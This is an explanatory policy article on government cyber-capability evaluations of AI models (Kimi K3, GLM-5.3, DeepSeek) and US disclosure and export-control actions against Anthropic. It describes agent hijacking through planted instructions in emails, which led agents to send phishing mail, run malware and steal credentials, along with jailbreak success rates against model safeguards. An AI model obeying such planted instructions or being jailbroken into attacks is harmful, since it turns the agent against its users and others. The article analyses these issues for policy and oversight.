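The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 and well below the best American models, and all the results they reported support this. The clearest difference from the American models is that Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of 41 tasks. This doesn't prove that it never could, because a model with a 7% chance of success on each task would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty.

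The later steps of the attack take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so Kimi K3's average of 17 steps doesn't mean it did half the work. These later steps include compromising the system that builds and distributes the company's software, and finally stealing data.

UK AISI and CAISI inferred from the one complete attack that Kimi K3 can, on its own, attack a small company's "weakly defended and vulnerable" systems if someone directs it to attack and gives it initial access to the network. This goes further than US AISI and UK AISI went in 2024, when they reported scores but did not say what kind of real target a model could attack.

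One success shows that the model can complete such an attack but gives little information about how often it would. With one success in ten attempts, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. UK AISI estimated that a run of the same length cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker could probably afford many failures if nobody noticed them.

The institutes warned that their network had no defenders or alarms and a ready-made route through it. At a real company, somebody might notice the attack. The words "weakly defended" and "vulnerable" narrow the claim to reflect those differences, but it is still an extrapolation from one simulated network to a whole class of real ones. A small company with poor security may resemble the test in having no monitoring, but it may also lack a complete route from the first computer to the valuable data. Trials on several networks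 with different layouts, some of them monitored, would be better evidence.

A model can complete the whole attack and still fail ExploitBench because the two tests require different skills. An intruder in a badly protected network may not need to write a browser exploit.

### GLM-5.3

On September 17, 2026, CAISI published another cyber assessment, of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In early December, this was still the newest model assessment on NIST's list of CAISI publications.

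Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. In their tests, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done in April, and simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. This doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a combined cyber index from the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, so the comparison is with the best closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

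## How has the Trump administration used AI cyber findings?

In 2025, Trump administration officials cited CAISI's published tests as evidence that Americans should avoid Chinese AI. In 2026, they turned their attention to the hacking ability of American models. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models for more than two weeks, and the administration published no test results to justify the withdrawal.

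### What officials asked CAISI to do

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the testing office CAISI in June 2025, he complained in a US Department of Commerce statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards". He rejected national security as an excuse for regulating American companies but kept it as a reason for testing. CAISI would look for vulnerabilities in both American and foreign systems, but for malign foreign influence only in adversaries' systems.

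Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July. It told CAISI to study Chinese models and "as appropriate, publish evaluations" of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", according to a letter to Lutnick from Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (Khanna, 2026). That instruction doesn't cover hacking, but a separate part of the plan put CAISI in charge of working with developers to test their advanced models for national security risks, including cyber risks.

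### Does the DeepSeek report show that foreign AI is dangerous?

Lutnick drew a broad conclusion from CAISI's September 2025 report on DeepSeek. "This weakness isn't just technical," he said in NIST's announcement. "It shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." In the same announcement, CAISI itself concluded that the models' security shortcomings and censorship "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security.

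DeepSeek's low hacking scores don't support Lutnick's conclusion. A model that is bad at breaking into computers is less useful to an attacker, and that weakness doesn't endanger its user. Users still have a reason to buy a better product, since a weak model may also be worse at finding flaws in their own software.

The hijacking results are much more relevant. Agent hijacking means planting instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials, so a company that gave such an agent access to its mail would be taking a real risk.

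NIST's announcement gives the ratio but not the two rates behind it, which could be 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%. The rates matter because an agent may meet many planted instructions. If it follows each one with probability $h$, independently of the others, the chance that it follows at least one of $n$ is

$$1 - (1 - h)^n.$$

With $n = 20$, a 12% hijacking rate gives a 92% chance of at least one hijacking, and a 1% rate still gives an 18% chance. These rates are only illustrations, but they show that a model can be far safer than DeepSeek's and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised.

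CAISI also tested the models' safeguards. When it used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In this test the user is the attacker, so the danger is mostly to other people. The result matters much more to a business that offers a chatbot to the public than to an employee who uses the model to summarize documents.

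Supporters of Lutnick's reading argue the weaknesses matter because so many people use the models. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies says Chinese models are easier to subvert and are spreading fast, "like Huawei on steroids". Representative Darin LaHood, a Republican, hoped the report would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

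One objection is that CAISI's sample was too small to support a claim about foreign AI. It covered one Chinese developer and two American ones, OpenAI and Anthropic. The news site MeriTalk noted that CAISI left out Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which others had found to generate misinformation and hateful language. In July 2026, CAISI called the performance of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 "mixed" on safeguards and security, a later result that also makes it harder to generalize about foreign AI.

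CAISI also ran the open-weight DeepSeek models without the filters that a company hosting them might add. American companies usually offer their closed models with such filters, so some of the gap may come from the filters rather than the models. The tests still fairly represent DeepSeek for anyone who downloads it and runs it unmodified, but they are less informative about a version that a provider has protected.

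CAISI cautioned that including models in the report did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general", and that its measurements had known limitations. NIST publications often carry disclaimers about commercial products, so this one doesn't invalidate the findings. But the disclaimer is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's claim that the report "is clear that American AI dominates".

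The tests support a warning against letting DeepSeek's 2025 models act on untrusted emails or web pages without extra protection, but they don't show that the models are vulnerable because they are Chinese. Requiring every model to pass a hijacking test before it handles government mail would address the weakness directly, while a ban on Chinese models would still allow a vulnerable American one. Justifying a ban would require other evidence, for example about where users' data goes.

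### The turn to American models

The administration's concern about American models began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications on its own. The company had given the model to about 50 organizations so they could repair their software. The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more access, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power.

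Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the White House's cyber office held two meetings with companies and trade groups about security concerns over Mythos and other advanced models, and was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The next day, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department removed the details from its website that month without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

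In May, Trump postponed signing an order on AI testing hours before its planned announcement. CyberScoop reported that the draft gave federal agencies 90 days to test new models. On June 2, he signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which asks developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The request applies to "covered frontier models", those that exceed a threshold on the NSA's secret benchmark.

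In the order, Trump wrote that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", but he cited no test result and named no model. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not provide for telling the public what the threshold is or which models exceed it. It also bars interpreting its testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing.

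### The action against Anthropic

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

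The department did not disclose its evidence. Five Democratic senators wrote in August that it had cited "an undisclosed national security concern later described as a narrow jailbreak finding" (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Their letter asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from an ability that creates unacceptable risk.

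If the senators' description is right, the finding was about Anthropic's safeguards, not its models' hacking ability. The 2024 testers had declined to use successful jailbreaks alone to judge Claude 3.5 Sonnet's risks. A jailbreak is more serious when the model is much better at hacking, because the person who gets past the safeguards gains more. To judge whether the finding justified a shutdown, an outsider would need to know which requests the jailbreak unlocked, how reliably it worked, and whether it gave attackers anything they couldn't already get from another model.

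Some critics suspect another motive. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since the company tried to limit military uses of Claude. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials were probably not very frightened by the model. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also criticizes the administration but accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Because the finding is still secret, outsiders can't tell which view is right.

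OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, on June 26. It said the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration approved a broad launch in early July. Here too, the published accounts include no test score that explains the request or the approval.

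A White House official said the voluntary testing framework that Trump had ordered was ready by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The administration did not publish it. By mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) in the legal publication Lawfare. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information.

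### Did CAISI stop publishing?

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on June 9, 2026 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Trump's order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's account, identifies National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI would keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which neither confirmed nor denied the pause.

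On June 30, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". On July 8, CAISI completed a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, which NIST published. A joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 by CAISI and UK AISI followed on July 23, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 followed in September.

So the pause was either short or partial. Officials may have lifted it after Budd's letter, made exceptions for Chinese models, or meant it only for American ones from the start. The public record doesn't show which happened, but all the assessments that followed were of Chinese models.

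As of early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI publications includes no full report on an American model since CAISI got its current name in 2025. The most recent is the joint report on OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. CAISI's later reports include American models only as comparisons. The GLM-5.2 report gives scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, while the text of the Kimi K3 assessment refers to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. These reports therefore show how well some American models hack, but don't give a full account of their weaknesses.

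CAISI also seems to have stopped testing for propaganda and censorship, the one subject the Action Plan named in its instruction on Chinese models. Khanna cites reports that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer include results on either, and he asked Lutnick whether it would test for them in future.

### Should the results stay secret?

The administration has said little publicly about the reasons for its secrecy. According to Gizmodo's summary, the instruction to CAISI came amid concern that criminals or hostile states could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed report could help attackers by showing which model is best at each attack or which jailbreaks work. Publishing the test questions would also risk contamination. Developers may be more willing to hand over unreleased models if they expect the government to keep the results private, and the June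 order promises them confidentiality.

These are good reasons to hide the test questions and working attacks, but weaker ones for hiding scores. CAISI has published scores on private benchmarks without releasing the questions. The pattern of publication is also odd if the aim is to keep information from attackers. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards, so its hacking score is immediately useful to criminals. An American company, by contrast, can still restrict a closed model after a bad result. The best defense of the pattern is that nobody can recall an open-weight model, so defenders need the warning more.

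Senator Ted Budd's case for disclosure is mainly about competition. In his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argues that open findings help American developers and researchers, and that CAISI's DeepSeek report helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Warner and his colleagues add that customers who can't predict when Washington will cut off an American model may choose a Chinese one. They note that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the action against Anthropic. This is weak evidence that customers are switching, since investors may have had other reasons to buy.

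Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Under the June order, the NSA helps write the benchmark, and its director decides which models exceed the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to find errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. Their staff already work in secure facilities, so the tests could stay classified, and the centers don't depend on money from AI developers. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

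In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked for a wider group of testers. Their letter, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, calls for CAISSI, as the office is now called, to get enough money and expertise, and for the Energy Department's laboratories and qualified private organizations to run independent tests. Several testers could check each other's results even if some details stayed classified.

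Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, makes the broadest objection, that the administration has in practice created a licensing system. He argues that a company that has seen the government shut down a competitor's models will treat a request as a command. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, and its author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order. Although the order's text contradicts this conclusion and OpenAI agreed to the delay, an AI company has strong reasons to comply with a request instead of losing weeks of sales while it fights in court.

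In the Center for American Progress article, Conner proposes that Congress let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Officials would then have to show their evidence to a judge, who could examine a classified test result without making it public.
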